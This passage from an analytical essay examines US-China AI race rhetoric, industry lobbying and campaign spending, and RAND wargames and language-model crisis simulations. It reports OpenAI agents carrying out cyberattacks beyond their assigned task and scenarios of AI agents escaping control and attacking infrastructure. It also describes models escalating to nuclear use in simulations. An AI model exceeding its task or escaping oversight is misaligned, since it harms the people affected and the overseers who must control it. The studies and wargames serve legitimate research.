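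In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which American companies could present as a threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they used it. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of race rhetoric. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the research groups the article describes.

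### Who wanted what

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before senators after a scandal over users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. This warning gave senators a patriotic reason to go easy on his company, though China had little to do with the scandal.

| Group | What it wanted | How the race supported the request |
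|---|---|---|
| Defence suppliers | Military contracts | Scale AI's chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States |
| AI developers | Data centres and fewer rules | OpenAI cited China in every proposal it sent the White House in 2025 |
| Chipmakers | Permission to export | Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
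| The Pentagon | Money and a mission | Its yearly AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| Politicians | A cause | The Trump administration's 2025 plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" |

This pattern does not prove that anybody exaggerated, because a company with a useful weapon would cite China even if the danger were as great as it claimed. Claims that the speaker could not support are better evidence of exaggeration. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer summarises, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his organisation would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

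### Commissions, contracts and careers

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion.

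The commission's membership shows that companies had an unusual opportunity to shape policy, but not that they bought it. The Pentagon had been trying to buy cloud computing on this scale since before the commission existed, and the proposed export controls also hurt American makers of chipmaking equipment.

Other contracts benefited AI companies more directly. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Most of these figures are ceilings, and they are small for the developers. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so rules and electricity probably matter far more to such a company than military sales. The partners also have disputes, as in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the limits the company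 placed on military use of its models.

Several officials who shaped AI policy came from organisations with a position on the race.

| Official | Earlier position | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | The security commission, and before that Oxford research on existential risk | Technology adviser in the Biden White House |
| Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan | CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University | Technology advisers in the Biden White House |
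| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | Head of science and technology policy under Trump |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | AI adviser in the Trump White House |
| David Sacks | Technology investor | Trump's AI "czar", until he left the post |

The first group helped to produce the chip controls of October 2022, and the second favoured exports and lighter regulation. Each administration seems to have recruited people who already agreed with it, so their careers explain who had access better than why policy changed. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of their positions. Matheny, for example, had studied catastrophic risks long before there was money in it, and his support for controls could easily have followed from his beliefs.

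### The 2025 wish lists

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds that Anthropic and Google framed their submissions in similar terms.

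The plan that emerged in July resembled a logroll. It promised builders faster permits, suppliers more government purchases, and developers some protection from state regulation. It also promised both to export more American AI and to enforce export controls more strictly, which offered something to each side of the debate over chips. But it did not address copyright, even though publishers also have lobbyists. Three weeks earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China.

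The argument was already common in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often appealed to rivalry between countries and that several senators linked unfettered development to American values. One chief executive opposed state-driven regulation by warning against the "Chinese model". In these arguments, China was both a competitor that would benefit from American regulation and an example of bad regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that mixing economic and security goals in this way is a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

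Companies spent money to spread the message. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, still far below Meta's $24 million. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. His veto is consistent with both successful lobbying and ordinary disagreement about policy.

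### Campaign money on both sides

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $12.5 million each. The network favours light national regulation and says it opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

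Its chief opponent, Public First, also gets some of its funding from an AI company, Anthropic, and supports candidates who want stricter rules. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law and was running for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost the primary in June 2026 by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

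| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred policy | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) analysed election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. He found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network's largest spending in those races was more than $4.1 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost, according to Stan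 (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman had by then backed out of giving another $25 million, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Snyder's theory assumes that the people who pay for a coalition's programmes each lose too little to organise against them. That holds for taxpayers, but a data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, which gives them more reason to organise. In a CNBC survey, 63 per cent of registered voters said they would oppose a data centre within 10 miles of home. In the same survey, 52 per cent wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, and 32 per cent did not. Such opposition makes an open-ended race harder to sustain, but it does not necessarily make voters friendlier to China. The two super PAC networks disagree far more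 about regulation than about whether America should lead.

### Chinese firms, ministries and soldiers

Chinese interest groups have comparable reasons to promote AI. The state's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) for its third phase in 2024, and in January 2025 the Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financing to AI companies and their suppliers over five years. Domestic chipmakers such as Huawei gain when Beijing discourages purchases of American chips, while Alibaba and ByteDance lose because they want the best chips they can get. Provinces compete for the same industries, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. Snyder expected this kind of restraint from a unified leadership.

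China's armed forces also draw on the technology industry. Xi made military-civil fusion (the policy of using civilian technology and companies for military purposes) a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to direct it. CSET's researchers examined published military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found private companies and civilian universities selling AI to the armed forces alongside the state-owned defence groups. Palantir does similar work in the United States, but a Chinese company has less freedom to refuse, and outsiders cannot look up its lobbying or political donations.

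If China has such a coalition, it appeals to a different threat. While American companies warn that China will reach AGI first, Chinese officials more often warn of dependence on American technology, which justifies subsidies for domestic chips even to people who don't believe in superintelligence. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer reports that China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only in stating that the country will explore ways to develop it, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. A secret project could still exist, but running one on the American scale would be difficult without large numbers of chips in a few places.

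### How far the race is real

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk also reflected real changes in strategy. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique, that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

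Rendall and his co-authors think that some people who say China is racing the United States in AI believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the industry's lobbying with the cases in Snyder's book. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China. They worry that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

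Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the competition is real. It says democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of advanced models, and could squander it by helping China catch up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The bargaining model offers a stronger reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique, because in that model a declining state has a motive for war even if its rival is not racing and means no harm. A Chinese company that reached AGI while chasing customers could shift the balance of power as much as a state project would. The critique should therefore lower an American leader's estimate of China's hostility, but it should lower the estimate of the coming shift in power only to the extent that commercial efforts move more slowly than a national one.

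Public claims about the size of the gap tend to suit whatever the speaker wants done about it.

| Who and when | Claim | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | China is determined to overtake America by 2030 | Infrastructure and lighter rules |
| Anthropic, in its paper on 2028 | Democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power | Tighter chip controls |
| David Sacks, August 2026 | China will win if models must pass government tests before release | No compulsory testing |
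| President Trump, September 2026 | America leads China and everybody else | No slowdown |

mtslive's *America First* notes that the same people sometimes make conflicting claims about how close China is. Measurements give a less dramatic picture. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. This covers models that outsiders can test. Neither government can easily measure what the other country's laboratories have not released.

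A seven-month lead is compatible with every claim in the table except Sacks's, which depends on how testing would work. He made the claim in a podcast that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes, comparing the proposal with the approval of drugs and aircraft, which can take years. His warning applies much better to a long slowdown in research than to a short delay in releases. If testing delayed each American release by two months without slowing research, the lead in released models would fall from seven months to five and stay there. A slowdown in research is more serious because the loss accumulates. If American progress ran at 80 per cent of its old speed and Chinese progress did not slow, the lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month and disappear after 35 months.

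### The companies that asked to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). This is roughly the opposite of what a coalition for racing should want. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, which were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that in July OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

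Altman agreed, as did Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Laboratory staff also called for a slower pace. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over the danger days earlier, reportedly before his shares vested. Trump refused, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax".

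Snyder's theory fits this episode poorly. It predicts that companies will sell alarm about a rival and that a national leader will have to restrain them. Two explanations might reconcile the theory with what happened. Politicians may have come to believe the story their backers once told, and kept believing it after the companies no longer needed it. Or Trump may have been answering other members of the coalition, such as the investors behind Leading the Future, who had not changed their minds. Both are plausible, but neither is easy to check. Trump may instead simply have thought that a slowdown was a bad deal for a country that was ahead.

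Critics answered that the call for restraint was self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everybody to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that his proposals would burden newcomers more than established companies. If testing cost $50 million per model, for example, a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on each model, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Exempting small developers would remove most of the established companies' advantage, but the leader would still benefit if the ranking among the largest companies stayed fixed.

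Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, so his proposals would slow competitors at home and abroad. But some facts count against a purely selfish reading. Musk's company was behind and so had little reason to endorse a freeze. In a November post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces, Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is a long delay in this industry, although it hurts a leading company less, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason.

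Anthropic's accusers can also be suspected of self-interest. Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning using regulation to protect itself, and Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI. An analyst who looks only for motives will find one for every position in this dispute. A fairer test would state in advance what self-interest predicts. If it explains Anthropic's support for pacing, the company should support pacing less once it falls behind, and should oppose any rule that burdens it more than its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic's response to a bill based on them could help test these predictions.

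On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so the companies could reassure an uneasy public without giving the government power to stop them.

### Chips and the dialogue with Beijing

The coalition has never agreed about exports. Nvidia wants to sell to China and calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants them tightened. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes security experts' fury when the administration resumed sales of the weaker H20 chip. Each company's position fits its business, which supports the theory's assumption about motives. The theory is less accurate about outcomes. It predicts that groups that trade favours will each get their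 programme, but a government cannot both sell China a chip and withhold it. Policy instead swung back and forth as different members prevailed.

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which otherwise differ little in content and include a promise of a channel for reporting incidents. On November 10, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay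 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The dialogue is weak evidence against the idea that a race coalition can block all cooperation. It cancels no contracts and limits no company's research, so nobody in the coalition had much reason to fight it. Limits on computing power or on the speed of progress would be a harder test. They would also be hard to verify, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre is computing.

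Race rhetoric may already have made such limits harder to reach. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance had weakened the position of people in China who were arguing for safety rules. When Amodei proposed a slower pace the following year, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei's support for chip controls made it easy to see his proposal that way.

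These groups can make war more likely without wanting one. Suppose that alarm about China earns a company an extra $2 billion a year but raises the yearly chance of war by half a percentage point, and that a war would cost the company $200 billion. The added risk costs it an expected $1 billion a year, so it gains by spreading alarm. If the war would cost the country $5 trillion, the country's expected loss is $25 billion a year. The company would still have reason to oppose an attack on China, because retaliation could hit its data centres. Pressure from the AI industry is therefore more likely to produce a faster build-up and weaker agreements than a decision to strike.

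## Exercises and experiments with people deciding in AI crises

Industries and agencies can shape a country's AI policy for years, but in a crisis a few officials would decide. No government has yet had to make such a decision about a rival on the verge of AGI. The nearest substitute is a wargame, and RAND has run dozens of them since 2025.

### What a game can show

RAND's researchers use games to explore problems whose structure nobody yet understands. As players argue, they reveal which questions their decision depends on, which options they think they have and where well-informed people disagree. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative.

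Researchers can't estimate the probability of war from a game, because its designers choose the crisis and nobody knows how often a real one would resemble it. Games also have very few runs. Suppose six groups played a game and none recommended an attack. Even if they were a random sample of future governments, the true rate of attack could be nearly 40 per cent, because groups that attacked 39 per cent of the time would still produce six peaceful runs about once in 20 tries.

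RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the American president in emergencies, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players hear a briefing, discuss options that their fictional staff has prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse. Analysts then study the notes for the issues players argued over and the capabilities and plans they wanted. Every group finds something missing, which is to be expected because players are asked what the government lacks.

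### A Chinese moonshot

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

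Players who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

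The bargaining model predicts this for a state that expects its rival's dominance to last. But RAND did not assign these beliefs at random. A player who already favoured confrontation might have adopted the belief that justified it, so the exercise can't show that changing an official's view of AGI would change his advice.

The players' disagreement is not evidence of bias either, because nobody knows whether an AGI lead would last, and players can reasonably differ over how much risk of catastrophe to accept to stay ahead. They also sensibly recognised that they needed to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were technically credible. Experts dispute whether Beijing is racing towards AGI at all, but the script settled that question with an intelligence report that it was, so the exercise could not test whether officials would reach that conclusion too easily.

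Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, as AI companies did in their 2025 proposals to the White House. The players may have absorbed the companies' arguments or simply agreed with them about what slows AI development.

### An attack without an author

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of an exercise that begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players do not know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

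The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was loose, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

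Two officials can reason correctly from slightly different estimates and still give opposite advice in such a case. Suppose cooperating with China would do the United States 10 units of harm if China was the attacker, and mobilising against China would do 15 if an AI was to blame. Mobilising is better only if the probability that China did it is above 60 per cent, so an official who puts it at 55 per cent should recommend cooperation and a colleague who puts it at 65 per cent should recommend mobilisation. To find bias, researchers would have to show that players' estimates were too high for the evidence they had, or that players blamed China more than they would have blamed, say, France on the same evidence.

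Players handled uncertainty carefully when they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. This can be rational if another attack would do great harm, but it means uncertainty doesn't necessarily make officials cautious.

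Blame was hard to assign in other games too. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven runs in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. This weakens deterrence by threat of retaliation, because a state that expects such confusion may think it can sabotage a rival's data centres without being punished.

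### Access that is about to disappear

The Cyber Surprise scenario comes closest to the logic of preventive war. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes RAND's report on six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As the system comes into use, the Americans begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it.

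Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the idea of acquiring the model through intelligence operations. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in power and thought this could justify risking retaliation, although they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do or how advanced American models were.

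If the government will soon lose its access, it has a good reason to stop waiting, but that doesn't make a bad attack worthwhile. Suppose sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working. Success is worth 10 if LING MAO would otherwise give China a decisive advantage and nothing if it wouldn't, and retaliation subtracts 3 either way. If the access were going to last, the government could wait until it knew what LING MAO could do, and attack only if the system would give China that advantage.

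| Chance that LING MAO is decisive | Attack now | Wait and learn, if access lasts | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 40% | -1 | 0.8 | 0 |

In both rows the government would rather wait. If it is about to lose access, it should attack when the chance is 70 per cent but let the access go when it is 40 per cent. A player who wanted to attack at 40 per cent because he could not bear to lose the option would be making the kind of mistake that prospect theory describes. A player who thought the chance was 70 per cent would be reasoning well from a belief that might be wrong. The two players look the same to an observer, but RAND could distinguish them by asking each player to write down his estimate before the discussion, then telling half the groups that the access was permanent.

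Cyber Surprise also may not be about a hostile state. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, includes Cyber Surprise among its scenarios, and players had to consider that LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control. If it had, sabotaging it would mean attacking a government that was itself in trouble.

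RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attack, the danger that Burdette and Demelash had earlier analysed on paper. The game is used to explore when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what stabilises the competition. These are the right questions for the bargaining model, but RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet confirm or refute any prediction about preventive war.

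### Who plays and who writes the script

Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of them played in the same run, while another group had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between two groups could come from their members' experience, the changed script or chance. Having more participants adds less evidence than it might seem, because people in a group influence each other. For example, the ten exercises in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) had 119 participants but produced only ten group discussions.

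In both the Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency exercises, the players advise an American president and China's actions are scripted. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* describes 17 games, held in Europe or about it, that broadened the series. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. These exercises are useful for European planning, but they provide little evidence of how the Politburo would react to an American lead.

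A game is more like bargaining when the opponent can respond. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, a human security council and one played by AI faced the same Taiwan crisis, and a China team answered each council's decisions turn by turn. But the institute's staff played China, so China's moves were American guesses about Chinese behaviour.

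Scenario writers can also build their own view of a rival into an exercise. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. To explain why the exercise was needed, CSIS's *Red Kraken* cites a speech in which Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and concludes that China had declared that it intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. That is a possible reading of the speech, but a government can want to lead in setting international rules without seeking to dominate another country. Lawmakers can't test the hostile reading in an exercise whose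 simulated China is based on it.

The options offered to players also matter. If the fictional staff proposes sabotage and describes how it could succeed, players may overestimate its chances, as Friedman's officials overestimated the chances of whatever they were asked about.

Finally, nobody in a game can be killed or voted out. Players might therefore be bolder, or they might be more careful because colleagues are watching. One comparison suggests that people keep some of their inhibitions in games. The American military tried replacing human players with computer models in early wargames. Play became more "rational", but nuclear use also became more frequent, according to research by John Emery cited in Lamparth and his co-authors' study of a Taiwan game. The absence of political stakes is harder to correct. A player who recommends a retreat faces no audience cost and has no office to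 lose, so researchers cannot use these games to test whether private stakes make leaders more or less willing to fight.

### An AI-enabled weapon near Taiwan

A wargame from Stanford's Hoover Institution improved on the usual design by varying the scenario at random. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analysed the choices of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The experts had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

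The game takes place in 2026. A US carrier strike group faces many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, teams recommend a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams are told either that the weapon is highly accurate or that it is less so, and only some have a well-trained crew. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Teams then face a China that wants either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

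China's posture affected what the teams chose, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect. The first result counts against the crudest form of attribution bias, since a team that regarded China as hostile whatever it did would have responded the same way to both postures. The second is only weak evidence that experts ignore how reliable a weapon is. If the teams were split evenly, only 24 received each version of the weapon, and the share choosing an action would have to differ by around 40 percentage points between the two groups for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Teams might also have had good reason to restrict even an accurate weapon, because the president wanted to avoid escalation.

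The designers deliberately made a game with no best choice, so no team's decision was simply wrong. The teams tended to behave consistently. Those that chose aggressive actions in the first move did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time, while teams that began by de-escalating chose aggressive actions in the second move 65 per cent of the time. That fits the evidence from presidential deliberations that advisers' leanings matter, but a consistent hawk may simply have different values from a consistent dove. The 65 per cent figure is more worrying, because it means most teams that started cautiously turned aggressive after an accident.

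### The same game with language models

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model received descriptions of the players and simulated a whole team's discussion. Each played 80 games in the final version of the study.

| Players | Actions (of 21) chosen about as often as people chose them | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
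|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Counting the actions on which a model matched people can mislead, because it gives firing on a ship the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions but was the most confrontational of the three models. It was the most likely to fire on the Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. Adding the president's priorities to its instructions made it fire more often, although those priorities included avoiding escalation. All three models were more likely than people to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, so they did not favour escalation in every respect. In the second move, all three were more likely than people to expand defence production.

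The simulated experts also held discussions unlike those of human players, making short statements and rarely disagreeing even when told to debate. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's choices. This is a serious flaw for researchers who hope to make up for small human samples with thousands of simulated officials, because the psychological challenge to bargaining theory depends on differences between leaders. Newer models may play their parts better, but researchers would need to show that by comparing them with human players again.

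### Advice from a machine

In a real crisis, people are more likely to get advice from AI than to hand it the whole decision. They may then rely on the AI more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or less than its accuracy justifies, which is called algorithm aversion.

Following a machine's advice isn't always a bias. Suppose an official identifies aircraft correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a machine whose errors are independent of his is right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the machine is right about 63 per cent of the time, so he should change his answer. If the machine is right only 60 per cent of the time overall, it is right in about 39 per cent of their disagreements, and he should keep his answer.

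In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Unlike the Hoover game, the task had correct answers, so the researchers could identify mistakes.

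When asked to identify aircraft, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. It is reasonable to give more weight to a competent adviser, but the differences by knowledge suggest that a minister who has had a few briefings on AI could be more easily misled than one who has had none. However, identifying an aircraft is a small, quick task, and few of the participants would ever advise a government.

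A 2026 comparison of West Point cadets with members of the public found the cadets less prone to automation bias, an exception to the general finding that elites and the public make decisions in similar ways. Military training might teach cadets to question equipment, or West Point might attract people who already do. But cadets are years away from commanding anything, and a habit of doubting machines, which helps only when the machine is wrong, can lead an officer to reject a correct warning.

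People can eventually check the advice in these experiments, but they may never be able to tell whether a forecast of how far a rival's AI will shift the balance of power was right. If an AI system wrongly tells a leader that his country faces a steep decline, automation bias could lead him to attack, and algorithm aversion would prevent that. If the system correctly forecasts a mild decline and his own estimate is too gloomy, aversion could cause the war instead. Whether either bias favours war therefore depends on which way the system errs. The three models in the Taiwan game differed enough that governments could get different advice depending on which one they bought.

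## Crises simulated with language models

Governments can learn what a language model tends to advise by having it repeatedly play the leader of a state in a simulated crisis. According to League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people play dozens over months. A model can also write out its reasoning before every move, which cabinets rarely do.

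Officials may well consult such models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models could still shape the assessments and options that decision-makers receive.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation that came soon after reports that the Pentagon was testing five models on military planning. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, all of which are now obsolete. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries and chose from 27 kinds of action on each of 14 simulated days. The researchers scored each action from -2 for de-escalation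 to 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare or absent for most of the models but made up about 7 per cent of the actions chosen by the version of GPT-4 without safety training.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

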